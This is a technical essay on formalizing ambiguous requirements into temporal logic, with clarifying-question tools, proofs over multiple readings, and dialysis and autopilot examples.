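*Feedback Makes Perfect* uses a loop in which the model restates its formula and receives either an acceptance or a correction in English. In the two-brake example, the first restatement included the word "both", which would show the error to someone who knows no logic. But the small model needed seven rounds to fix the error, so most of that person's attention would go to a model that couldn't use their answer.

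### Short behaviours

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, avoid showing the user formulas. Their tool, ARTEMIS, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the requirement into phrases and writes several candidate translations of each phrase in a restricted English such as FRETISH.
2. The user confirms that the phrases together preserve the whole requirement and that each could fit a part of the restricted grammar.
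3. For one phrase at a time, the tool finds a short behaviour that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the user accepts or rejects it.
4. The tool discards the candidates that disagree with the answer, and continues until no behaviour separates those that remain.

One autopilot requirement is that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. The phrase doesn't specify when the pull-up starts or how long it lasts. The model produced nine candidates, and three questions narrowed these to one, "at next point pullup". Each behaviour showed only whether the pull-up was on or off in each state, because the tool handles the sensor limits and the other conditions separately.

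The tool chooses behaviours that split the candidates as evenly as possible. If n_allow(t) candidates allow a behaviour t and n_forbid(t) forbid it, the tool looks for the t with the largest value of

min(n_allow(t), n_forbid(t))

A question can be judged by the number of candidates that the user's answer is certain to eliminate. If every answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, finding the intended one among n takes about log₂ n questions, or about ten for 1,000 candidates. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, asks questions that separate the two most likely candidates. Each answer may eliminate only one candidate, so finding the intended one can take n − 1 questions.

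Mendoza and colleagues compared ARTEMIS and LTLTalk on 218 real requirements for systems including a lung ventilator, an autopilot and robots in the nuclear industry. The most questions needed for any requirement was 11 with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk. The average difference was much smaller, with LTLTalk needing 1.74 times as many questions as ARTEMIS overall and 2.52 times as many for requirements with more than ten candidates.

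A question can't always split the candidates evenly. If no behaviour satisfies more than one candidate, rejecting a behaviour eliminates only one of them. Candidates that differ only in a deadline can be split evenly, so ten questions would settle on one deadline out of a thousand for "as soon as possible". But by the last questions, the author would have to judge 499 milliseconds against 500, a difference they have no view on. The search would still produce an exact number, and a later reader might think the author had meant it.

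### One case taken from the code

Monty, the tool by Liu and colleagues, formalizes statements about Java code, so it can also use the code as evidence. A language model writes five candidate formulas for a statement, and a test generator runs the code to check which formulas it satisfies. Monty also scores how well each candidate's English description matches the original statement and discards any that average below 0.6 over eight comparisons. It then keeps the best-scoring candidate that the code satisfies and the best-scoring one that the code violates. If both exist, it shows the user a case that the code can produce and on which the two formulas differ.

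Suppose the statement is that a result x "is positive" and the code sometimes returns 0. The code satisfies x ≥ 0 but fails x > 0, so asking is worthwhile because the choice of reading determines whether the code has a bug. If the code never returns 0, it satisfies both formulas, and Monty picks one without asking. If Monty picks x ≥ 0, a programmer who later changes the code could find that the specification permits a zero nobody approved.

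The table compares the model's first formula with Monty's final answer on the 416 machine-written descriptions (the main set) and the 39 written by a researcher (the small set).

| Descriptions | Model | First formula correct | Monty's answers | Monty's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main set | GPT-oss | 355 of 416 (85.3%) | 402 | 373 (92.8%) |
| main set | Qwen2.5-Coder | 312 of 416 (75.0%) | 344 | 315 (91.6%) |
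| small set | GPT-oss | 29 of 39 (74.4%) | 38 | 33 (86.8%) |
| small set | Qwen2.5-Coder | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 27 | 23 (85.2%) |

Monty's precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is much higher than that of the first formulas. For Qwen2.5-Coder, though, nearly all of the gain comes from withholding doubtful answers rather than from asking the author. On the main set, Monty produces three more correct formulas than before and leaves 72 tasks unanswered. On the small set, it produces two fewer correct formulas. An engineer may well still prefer a missing answer to a wrong one.

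The questions cannot have contributed much. Liu and colleagues count 31 tasks, over all the sets and both models, in which Monty asked a question and at least one of the two candidates was correct. For each model, nine of these were on the main set and one was on the small set. Monty chose the correct candidate in 26 of the 31. Its simulated user answered by running the reference formula on the case shown, so the five failures probably came from another step, such as the search for a usable case. Liu and colleagues think a larger study may be needed to show how often such questions arise.

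The one question they describe in detail, about inserting a null element into a list, is also a weak test. One of the two candidate formulas crashes when evaluated on a null element, so it is badly written and hardly a reading an author might have meant.

### Simulated and real users

The evidence that people can answer these questions well is thinner than the results suggest.

| Study | People involved | Who answered |
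|---|---|---|
| nl2spec (Cosler and colleagues) | five experts wrote sentences and formulas | apparently the researchers |
| ARTEMIS (Mendoza and colleagues) | three experts listed plausible readings | a program that used an expert's formula |
| Monty (Liu and colleagues) | one researcher wrote 39 descriptions | a program that used the reference formula |
| LTL surveys (Greenman and colleagues) | 158 students and 29 researchers | the participants, about formulas supplied to them or written by them |
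| TiCoder (described by Lahiri) | 15 professional developers | the developers, about benchmark tasks |

TiCoder comes closest to a realistic test. It helped the developers a great deal, but they still got about one judgement in six wrong.

Simulated users never make mistakes, so testing with them makes any method that permanently eliminates candidates look more reliable than it would be with real people. If a person answers each question correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of answering 11 questions without an error is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. In the remaining cases, the tool would usually discard the intended formula and be unable to recover it. Asking fewer questions therefore improves reliability as well as saving time, but a tool should also let users change their answers.

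Greenman and colleagues tested how people judge a behaviour against a formula, which is probably harder than judging it against an English requirement. Their surveys still contain a useful warning about presentation. In the second round, they wrote each behaviour as a row of letters and explained separately that the last state repeated forever; in the third, they replaced the letters with pictures and labelled the transitions. ARTEMIS also relies on behaviours that end in a repeating cycle, and a user who overlooks the repetition is judging a different behaviour from the one shown.

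### Questions in a commercial coding tool

Kiro is a coding tool in which a written specification guides a language model. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes how the tool questions users before it generates any code. This account comes from Kiro's maker and contains no measurements of users' answers.

A language model first rewrites vague requirements in more testable terms. It then formalizes each one several times, and a solver groups the equivalent formulas. If the semantic entropy of the groups is low, Kiro takes the most common formula. If the entropy is very high, Kiro rejects the translation and the requirement needs rewording. If the entropy is in between, Kiro compares the two most common formulas and turns their difference into a question with two options, such as whether "remove the record" means deleting it or only hiding it from users. Option A always keeps the requirement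 as it is, and option B changes it.

Kiro also asks about conflicts between requirements, situations that no requirement covers, and surprising behaviours that the specification allows or forbids. A language model selects which behaviours to show because there can be far too many to show them all. Through these questions, an author may discover that the leading formula is wrong even when the sampled candidates agree, which comparing the candidates would not reveal.

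The two options are too restrictive, however. An author may accept either result, want a third one, or not know. A choice between the two most common formulas also leaves out any less common reading. If option A leaves the words "remove the record" in place, the next reader will face the same ambiguity unless someone records the answer beside the wording.

Kiro's main example also shows a tool making decisions before it asks. Under the original requirements, deleting a property from a rental platform must both "remove" the record and retain it for audits. The rewriting step resolves this conflict by retaining the record, which the text supports. It also adds a rule that the platform must refuse to delete a property with active leases. The rule is sensible, but nothing in the original text requires it, and Kiro describes the whole step as automatic. Like VERIMED's rewrites, the step gives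 the text a clearer meaning without establishing that the author intended it. Users can even have a language model answer the later questions for them, without anyone being consulted about the intended meaning.

Kiro cites two studies to support its case. According to Kiro, *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), by Larbi and colleagues, found that making clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory lowers the rate of correct programs at the first attempt by 20–40%. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), by Yang and colleagues, is cited as finding that underspecified prompts are about twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or prompt. As Kiro describes them, both studies measure the harm done by unclear prompts, not whether asking questions reduces it. Kiro also cites a less favourable study by Norheim and colleagues (2024), which found only weak evidence that language models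 can formalize requirements. Kiro replies that in its own evaluation, models were good at formalizing what a requirement states explicitly, and that the harder problem is unwritten background knowledge. Without that knowledge, the solver can produce questions about impossible situations, such as an order that a customer cancels before submitting it.

### When the right answer is missing

All of these methods can fail when no candidate matches what the author meant. Mendoza and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate up to 1,000 candidates per requirement. Experts listed up to 64 plausible readings per requirement, but for 31 of the 218 requirements, no candidate matched any of them. Current models may do better. For the comparison with LTLTalk, the researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so an acceptable answer was always available. Without those formulas, questions about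 the 31 requirements could only have led to a wrong formula or none.

Questions that distinguish between candidate formulas can miss an error that all the candidates share. Suppose the brake requirement's author wants the autopilot to stay off until the pilot re-engages it, and the only candidates are the same-state and next-state formulas. The author rejects a one-step delay, which leaves the same-state formula. Both formulas allow the autopilot to switch itself back on after braking, but no question reveals this because the candidates don't differ on it. Showing the author a few behaviours that the remaining formula allows, selected without reference to the other candidate, might reveal the problem.

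Even then, the vocabulary may be too small. If the behaviour shows only the brake and the autopilot, the author can't tell whether the pilot pressed the re-engage switch, so the answer to "is this allowed?" is "it depends". A tool that accepts only yes or no forces the author to guess. TiCoder's third option, "undef", is better, but asking what the answer depends on would be better still, since the reply could identify the missing proposition.

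### Whose answer counts

The author may also be the wrong person to ask. A programmer can say what a sentence about a dialysis alarm meant, but a nurse is more likely to know when the alarm is needed. In Kiro's example, the property owner wants to delete a record, but tenants and auditors also have an interest in what happens to it. A formula based on the owner's answers could be perfectly faithful to a requirement that harms the tenants. Validating the requirement would then involve different people than checking that the formula is faithful to it.

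If several people share responsibility for a requirement and disagree about it, voting on each behaviour isn't a safe way to combine their answers. Suppose one engineer reads the brake requirement as the same-state formula, another as the next-state formula, and a third as G(e → F¬a), which requires the autopilot to be off eventually.

| Behaviour | Same-state | Next-state | Eventually | Majority |
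|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake and autopilot both on; then both off | forbids | allows | allows | allows |
| brake on, autopilot off; then brake off, autopilot on | allows | forbids | allows | allows |
| brake and autopilot both on; then only autopilot on; then both off | forbids | forbids | allows | forbids |

The majority's answers don't match any of the three readings. Each engineer has a consistent view, but a tool that collected votes would search for a formula nobody had in mind. It would be better to show the engineers where they disagree and have someone with authority choose a reading and rewrite the sentence.

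### When to ask

Each question takes time. In the last round of Greenman and colleagues' study, participants had 19 questions in a 25-minute session, or about 80 seconds each. At that pace, the requirement that needed 11 questions in ARTEMIS would take about 15 minutes, and the one that needed 93 in LTLTalk would take about two hours. People with hundreds of requirements to clarify will probably start to answer carelessly, so a tool has to be selective about which questions it asks.

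A simple calculation helps. Let q be the probability that the default reading is wrong, r the probability that the answer to a question will be wrong, L the loss from using a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. Using the default has an expected loss of qL, and asking has an expected loss of c + rL, so asking is worthwhile if

(q − r)L > c

For the dialysis machine's air limit at a flow of exactly 200 mL/min, L includes harm to a patient, so even a small doubt justifies asking. For the order of a list after removing duplicates, L may be close to zero. If the author has no settled view, r is hard to define, and the tool should ask the author to decide rather than to recall what they meant.

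The hardest number to estimate is q. Agreement between samples is a poor guide because a model may produce the same wrong reading every time. Even when all its candidates agree, a tool should therefore ask about some high-stakes cases, such as the endpoints of a safety limit or what happens after an alarm stops.

Choosing a default is reasonable when a mistake would be easy to correct or when the field has a firm convention. But the tool should record the choice, whether a person or a model made it, and a behaviour on which the alternatives differ. Many tools make such choices silently. According to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, models tend to fall back on "eventually" when a requirement has no clear timing. This is a poor default for a safety rule because it is among the weakest deadlines, and a reviewer who sees only the operator F can't tell whether the author asked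 for it. A note such as "no deadline given, so any finite delay is allowed" would make the problem obvious.

**Leaving the matter open** makes sense when the author is happy with any option or when nobody needs the answer yet. If any option will do, one formula can allow them all. If the answer can wait, the tool can keep the candidates separate. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that keeps them separate when a phrase such as "while avoiding A" may apply to part of a task or to all of it. The method returns a set of formulas, merging any that are equivalent. For example, a robot told to go to B and then to C while avoiding A may have to avoid A only on the second leg or on both. A route that avoids A on both legs satisfies either reading, so if that route is as good as any other, the tool doesn't need to interrupt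 the person who gave the instruction.

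## What a proof establishes when several readings remain

A robot that avoids A on both legs of its route has followed its instruction on either reading, so nobody needs to ask which one the speaker meant. The same reasoning works for a whole system. Let B be the set of behaviours that the system can produce, and suppose the requirement still has k readings, with denotations D₁ to Dₖ. What engineers can claim after a proof depends on where B lies:

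- B ⊆ D₁ ∩ … ∩ Dₖ: the system meets the requirement on every reading.
- B ⊆ Dᵢ for one particular i: the system meets the requirement if the author meant reading i.
- B ⊆ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ: every behaviour satisfies some reading, but different behaviours may satisfy different readings, and the system as a whole need not meet any of them.

A proof that covers only the union shows that each run satisfies at least one reading, but not that all runs satisfy the same one. Suppose the brake requirement has a same-state and a next-state reading. In some runs the autopilot goes off one state after the pilot brakes, which only the next-state formula allows. In others it comes back on the instant the pilot releases the brake, which only the same-state formula allows. Each run satisfies one of the formulas, but the system violates both. If these are the only two readings, it fails the requirement whichever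 one the author meant.

Logicians who study ambiguous sentences guard against the same mistake. In *A Tableaux Calculus for Ambiguous Quantification*, an ambiguous sentence is valid only if all its disambiguations are valid, and false only if all of them are false. Even the law that "A and B" implies A fails if A is ambiguous, because the two occurrences of A may have different readings. A proof for the union likewise lets the reading change from one behaviour to the next.

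A proof for the intersection shows that the system satisfies every listed reading, but the intended reading may be missing from the list. A system can satisfy both brake formulas and still be wrong if the requirement's author expected the pilot to re-engage the autopilot.

### Dialysis fluid between 33 and 40 °C

One requirement that Hall and Eiers ran through VERIMED is "The DF temperature parameter must be within 33 to 40°C", where DF is the dialysing fluid. The model produced three treatments of the endpoints. The table adds a fourth and shows which readings each of three controllers would meet. A behaviour here is a single temperature, T.

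| Temperatures the controller can produce | 33 < T < 40 | 33 < T ≤ 40 | 33 ≤ T < 40 | 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5 to 39.5 | met | met | met | met |
| 33.5 to 40 | not met | met | not met | met |
| 33 to 40 | not met | not met | not met | met |

If a controller stays between 33.5 and 39.5 °C, its engineers can claim compliance without finding out whether the author meant the range to include its endpoints. Once the controller can reach 40 °C, they can make only a conditional claim, that it complies if the range includes 40.

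The bottom row can also illustrate the union. If the author remembers that exactly one endpoint was meant to count, but not which one, only the two middle readings remain. Each temperature from 33 to 40 satisfies at least one of them, but the controller that produces all these temperatures meets neither, because each reading excludes one endpoint.

VERIMED's rewrite of the requirement ends in "inclusive", which selects the most permissive of the four readings. A proof against the rewritten text therefore supports the weakest claim, and a reader couldn't tell from the proof that a stricter reading had been available.

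The rewrite also replaces "parameter" with "setting", which may matter more than the endpoints. The requirements come from *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* (Mashkoor, 2016), which lists 33–40 °C in a table of values that the user sets before treatment. Read that way, the requirement limits what the user may enter. A proof about the fluid's temperature would not show that the machine rejects a setting of 45 °C, and none of the four columns covers this.

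The software also gets the temperature only from a sensor. According to the British medical device alert MDA/2019/024 (2019), a faulty temperature sensor in some Dialog+ dialysis machines could leave the fluid more than 1 °C away from the programmed value. If a controller keeps the sensor's value at or below 39.5 °C, an error of that size could put the real temperature above 40.5 °C. The claim that the controller meets every reading of the requirement therefore depends on the assumption that the sensor's error is less than half a degree.

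### When no design satisfies every reading

Now add two duties that the original document doesn't contain: the machine must sound an alarm whenever the temperature is outside the range, and it must not sound one when the temperature is inside. If I is the range, the requirement is

(T ∉ I → alarm) ∧ (T ∈ I → ¬alarm)

At exactly 40 °C, the alarm must stay silent if the range includes 40 and sound if it doesn't, so no output satisfies both readings. We can't rely on the controller to avoid this case by keeping the fluid below 40 °C, because the alarm exists for when the controller fails. Fluid that overheats from 39 to 41 °C passes through 40, and a sensor that reports tenths of a degree may well show 40.0, so someone has to decide whether the alarm should sound at that reading.

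An ordinary consistency check would not find this conflict, because it only tests whether some combination of temperature and output satisfies all the readings, and 37 °C with the alarm silent does. To find the conflict, the engineer has to look for temperatures at which every possible output violates at least one reading. With all four readings included, these temperatures are 33 and 40 °C.

Mashkoor's alarm rules avoid the problem. During treatment the software must disconnect the dialyser (the filter that cleans the blood) and sound an alarm if the temperature "exceeds" 41 °C or "falls below" 33 °C. These verbs exclude the limits themselves. *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Active Medical Devices* (2017) translates a similar rule, with a limit of 42 °C, as a strict inequality. The highest setting, 40 °C, is also one degree below the upper alarm limit, so fluid at exactly 40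 °C needs no alarm on any reading of the range.

The rule for bypass mode, in which the fluid no longer flows through the dialyser, is less precise. Bypass begins when the temperature goes beyond "permissible limits", and the dialyser may stay separated until the temperature is back within "acceptable limits". Mashkoor gives no number for either. The upper limit could be 40 °C, which is the highest setting and the value used in VERIMED's rewrite, or 41 °C, where the alarm starts.

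If the fluid cools from 42 to 40.5 °C, the dialyser should be reconnected to the fluid under a limit of 41 °C but remain separated under a limit of 40 °C. If bypass has to end as soon as the temperature is acceptable, no machine can satisfy both readings of the requirement between 40 and 41 °C. Staying in bypass isn't a harmless default, because it interrupts the patient's therapy.

### Counting the combinations

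VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 dialysis requirements. If each of the 12 had just two readings, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The numbers of encodings that Hall and Eiers report would give about 2.3 million, although some of those numbers can't be right for five samples.

Checking a finished system against all 4,096 combinations of readings takes only 24 proofs, because a system that satisfies each reading separately also satisfies every combination of them. If one reading of a requirement is stricter than the others, a proof for that reading covers them all. For the temperature range, the strictest reading is 33 < T < 40. Neither of the two brake formulas is stricter than the other, so the engineer has to prove that the system satisfies both.

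The same shortcut helps with vague deadlines. If engineers prove that the aircraft always starts its heading adjustment within 50 milliseconds, they have also proved that it meets every longer deadline. They can report the 50-millisecond bound and leave "as soon as possible" undefined, unless someone thinks 50 milliseconds is too slow.

Combinations matter more when engineers reason from the requirements instead of checking a system against them. Suppose they want to derive a safety property φ from the twelve requirements, whichever readings the authors meant. Writing rⱼ and rⱼ′ for the two readings of requirement j, they can ask a solver whether

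(r₁ ∨ r₁′) ∧ … ∧ (r₁₂ ∨ r₁₂′) ⊢ φ

The formula on the left is equivalent to all 4,096 combinations joined with "or", so φ follows from it exactly when φ follows from each combination. Checking this takes only one query, though the solver may have to do much of the casework internally. When a requirement serves as a premise, the safe choice is the most permissive reading rather than the strictest, because whatever follows from the permissive reading also follows from the stricter ones.

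Checking that the requirements don't contradict each other is harder. A single behaviour that satisfies all 24 readings would show that every combination is consistent. If there isn't one, engineers can divide the requirements into groups that share no variables with each other and check each group separately. Three groups of four requirements need 3 × 16 = 48 checks, and twelve independent requirements need 24.

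The two air limits can't be separated this way, because both depend on the flow and set the same limit. Requirements can also affect each other indirectly, through a domain constraint or one of the 52 requirements that VERIMED didn't flag, so the groups should include these constraints and requirements too.

### Does checking every reading over-constrain the design?

A system built to satisfy every reading has to obey restrictions that nobody wanted. If the author meant to include 40 °C, a machine that does not allow this setting withholds an option that a doctor may need. Small restrictions also add up over a dozen requirements. The worst case is when someone mistakes deliberate freedom for competing readings, as with the vehicle that needs only one of its two brakes ready.

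But the objection applies only to designing for the intersection. Checking whether an existing design already lies within it adds no restrictions. If the controller was going to stay between 33.5 and 39.5 °C anyway, its engineers can make the stronger claim by proving that it does.

If the design fails the check, the engineers can compare how hard it would be to change the design with how hard it would be to ask the author. To satisfy both brake formulas, the autopilot has to stay off while the brake is on and for one state afterwards. Adding that extra state may take almost no effort. But if the brake sensor lags by one state, satisfying both formulas would require a new sensor, and asking is easier. Engineers can make this comparison separately for each requirement.

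A team that designs for every reading should record the extra strictness as a design choice and leave the requirement unchanged. Otherwise a later team may treat 33 < T < 40 as something the customer asked for and reject a better heater because it can reach 40 °C.

### What to record beside the proof

A conditional claim is honest only as long as its condition stays attached. "We proved that the software meets the temperature requirement" can mean several things, and a reader a year later won't know which. For the 33.5–39.5 °C controller, a short entry would be enough:

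| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result proved | the sensor's value stays between 33.5 and 39.5 °C |
| Assumptions | the heater works; the sensor is wrong by less than 0.5 °C |
| Readings covered | all four treatments of the endpoints |
| Reading not covered | the range limits what the user may enter |
| Undecided | whether an alarm is due at exactly 33 or 40 °C |

When the proof covers only some of the readings, the entry should also give the reason for choosing them. "The author confirmed it" and "the model wrote this formula most often" justify very different amounts of confidence.

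A choice deliberately left open needs its own entry, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the author approved several options or forgot about the question. *Specifications* (2024) points out that an unambiguous specification can describe nondeterministic behaviour, where several outputs are allowed. With a note such as "either brake is acceptable", the next engineer knows not to look for a missing reading.

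*Application of Validation Obligations to Security Concerns* (Stock, Mashkoor and Egyed, 2022) describes a systematic way to keep such records. A validation obligation links a requirement to a model, a checking technique and the parameters for the check, such as an LTL formula. Engineers can repeat the check whenever the model changes.

In Stock and colleagues' example, also a dialysis machine, one requirement is that staff have to log in to start the treatment. Their formula requires that whenever someone is logged in, the machine can start. The formula held in the first model but failed in a more detailed one, where maintenance staff could log in but not start treatment. Stock and colleagues concluded that the requirement was too broad and clarified that the *allowed* staff have to log in.

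I think the translation was at fault. "Has to log in to start" makes logging in necessary, but their formula makes it sufficient. The converse, that the machine can start only if someone is logged in, holds in both models. Still, because they had recorded the formula next to the sentence, the failed check led them to the mismatch.

A later example shows why the record should also include the reading in words. Stock and colleagues propose a requirement that the logged-in user must stay the same once treatment has started. Their sample formula forbids every later login, but they explain that the ban should last only until the treatment is over. An engineer who had only the formula would build a machine that nobody could log in to again after the first treatment started.

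### What aviation guidance asks for

Developers of airborne software usually seek approval under a standard called DO-178C, published by the US standards organisation RTCA. Its companion for formal methods, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), is also known as DO-333. Brown, Delseny and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the proposed contents while their group was still drafting it. Three of the proposals bear on underspecified requirements:

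- Review or analysis should show that a formula is a "conservative representation" of the informal requirement.
- Developers should describe and justify all the assumptions behind each formal analysis.
- If formal analysis replaces the usual measurement of how much code the tests exercise, developers should show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output.

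The last proposal could expose the gap in the brake requirement by prompting someone to ask what the autopilot should do after the pilot releases the brake. It also encourages requirement authors to state where they intend to allow more than one behavior, because they have to answer the question even if their answer is "either output is acceptable".

"Conservative" is harder to apply. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, quotes the draft's definition, under which any statement that is true of the formal representation must also be true of the thing it represents. If a requirement has several readings, the cautious interpretation is that the statement must be true on all of them. The formula that achieves this depends on the statement:

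- For "the code complies with the requirement", the formula must be at least as strict as every reading, so its denotation must lie within the intersection.
- For "the requirement guarantees that the fluid never exceeds 41 °C", the formula must be at least as permissive as every reading, so its denotation must contain the union.

One formula can serve both purposes only if all the readings have the same denotation. A reviewer therefore can't judge whether a formula is conservative without knowing what the engineers will use it for.

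Joyce raises a more basic worry that it isn't entirely clear what would count as an acceptable way to show that a formal model conservatively represents an informal text. He also notes that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, covers verification but not validation and takes the system requirements as an input. Developers could therefore meet all its objectives for a system requirement that doesn't say what its author meant. Brown and colleagues warn that precise notation is an advantage only if it preserves the intent of the informal requirement.

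In 2012, NASA commissioned a study because people expected developers to need more guidance than the DO-333 supplement gave. In that study, *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller worked through three examples for a flight guidance system, concentrating on evidence for the verification objectives.

### Monitoring or blocking undecided cases

Some decisions can wait until the system is in use. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) points out that even extensive verification can't guarantee that a system will meet its requirements at runtime, since the proof depends on a model of the world. If a requirement is measurable, users can monitor whether the system meets it during operation, and also record cases where the readings disagree. If the fluid reaches exactly 40 °C, the author has a real case to judge. If that doesn't happen in a year of use, the endpoint can probably stay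 undecided.

If a deadline is vague, the monitor can store each response time so that engineers can apply a limit chosen later. The monitor is of little use for "eventually", because no finite record can prove that an event will never happen.

Blocking an undecided case is safer when the system controls whether that case arises. Until someone decides about the endpoints, the machine can reject a setting of exactly 33 or 40 °C, which removes two rarely used options. It can't block overheating this way, so the engineers have to choose a provisional answer for the alarm. Sounding it at 40 °C is probably better, because a nurse can dismiss an unnecessary alarm but can't respond to one that never sounds.

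A monitor for several readings has to keep information from earlier runs. If it only checks that each run satisfies some reading, it will pass the autopilot that switches off late on one day and comes back on too early on another. It should instead keep a separate flag for each reading, set that flag when a run violates the reading, and never clear it. Once all the flags are set, the system has violated every reading on the list. For that autopilot, two runs could be enough to set them all.
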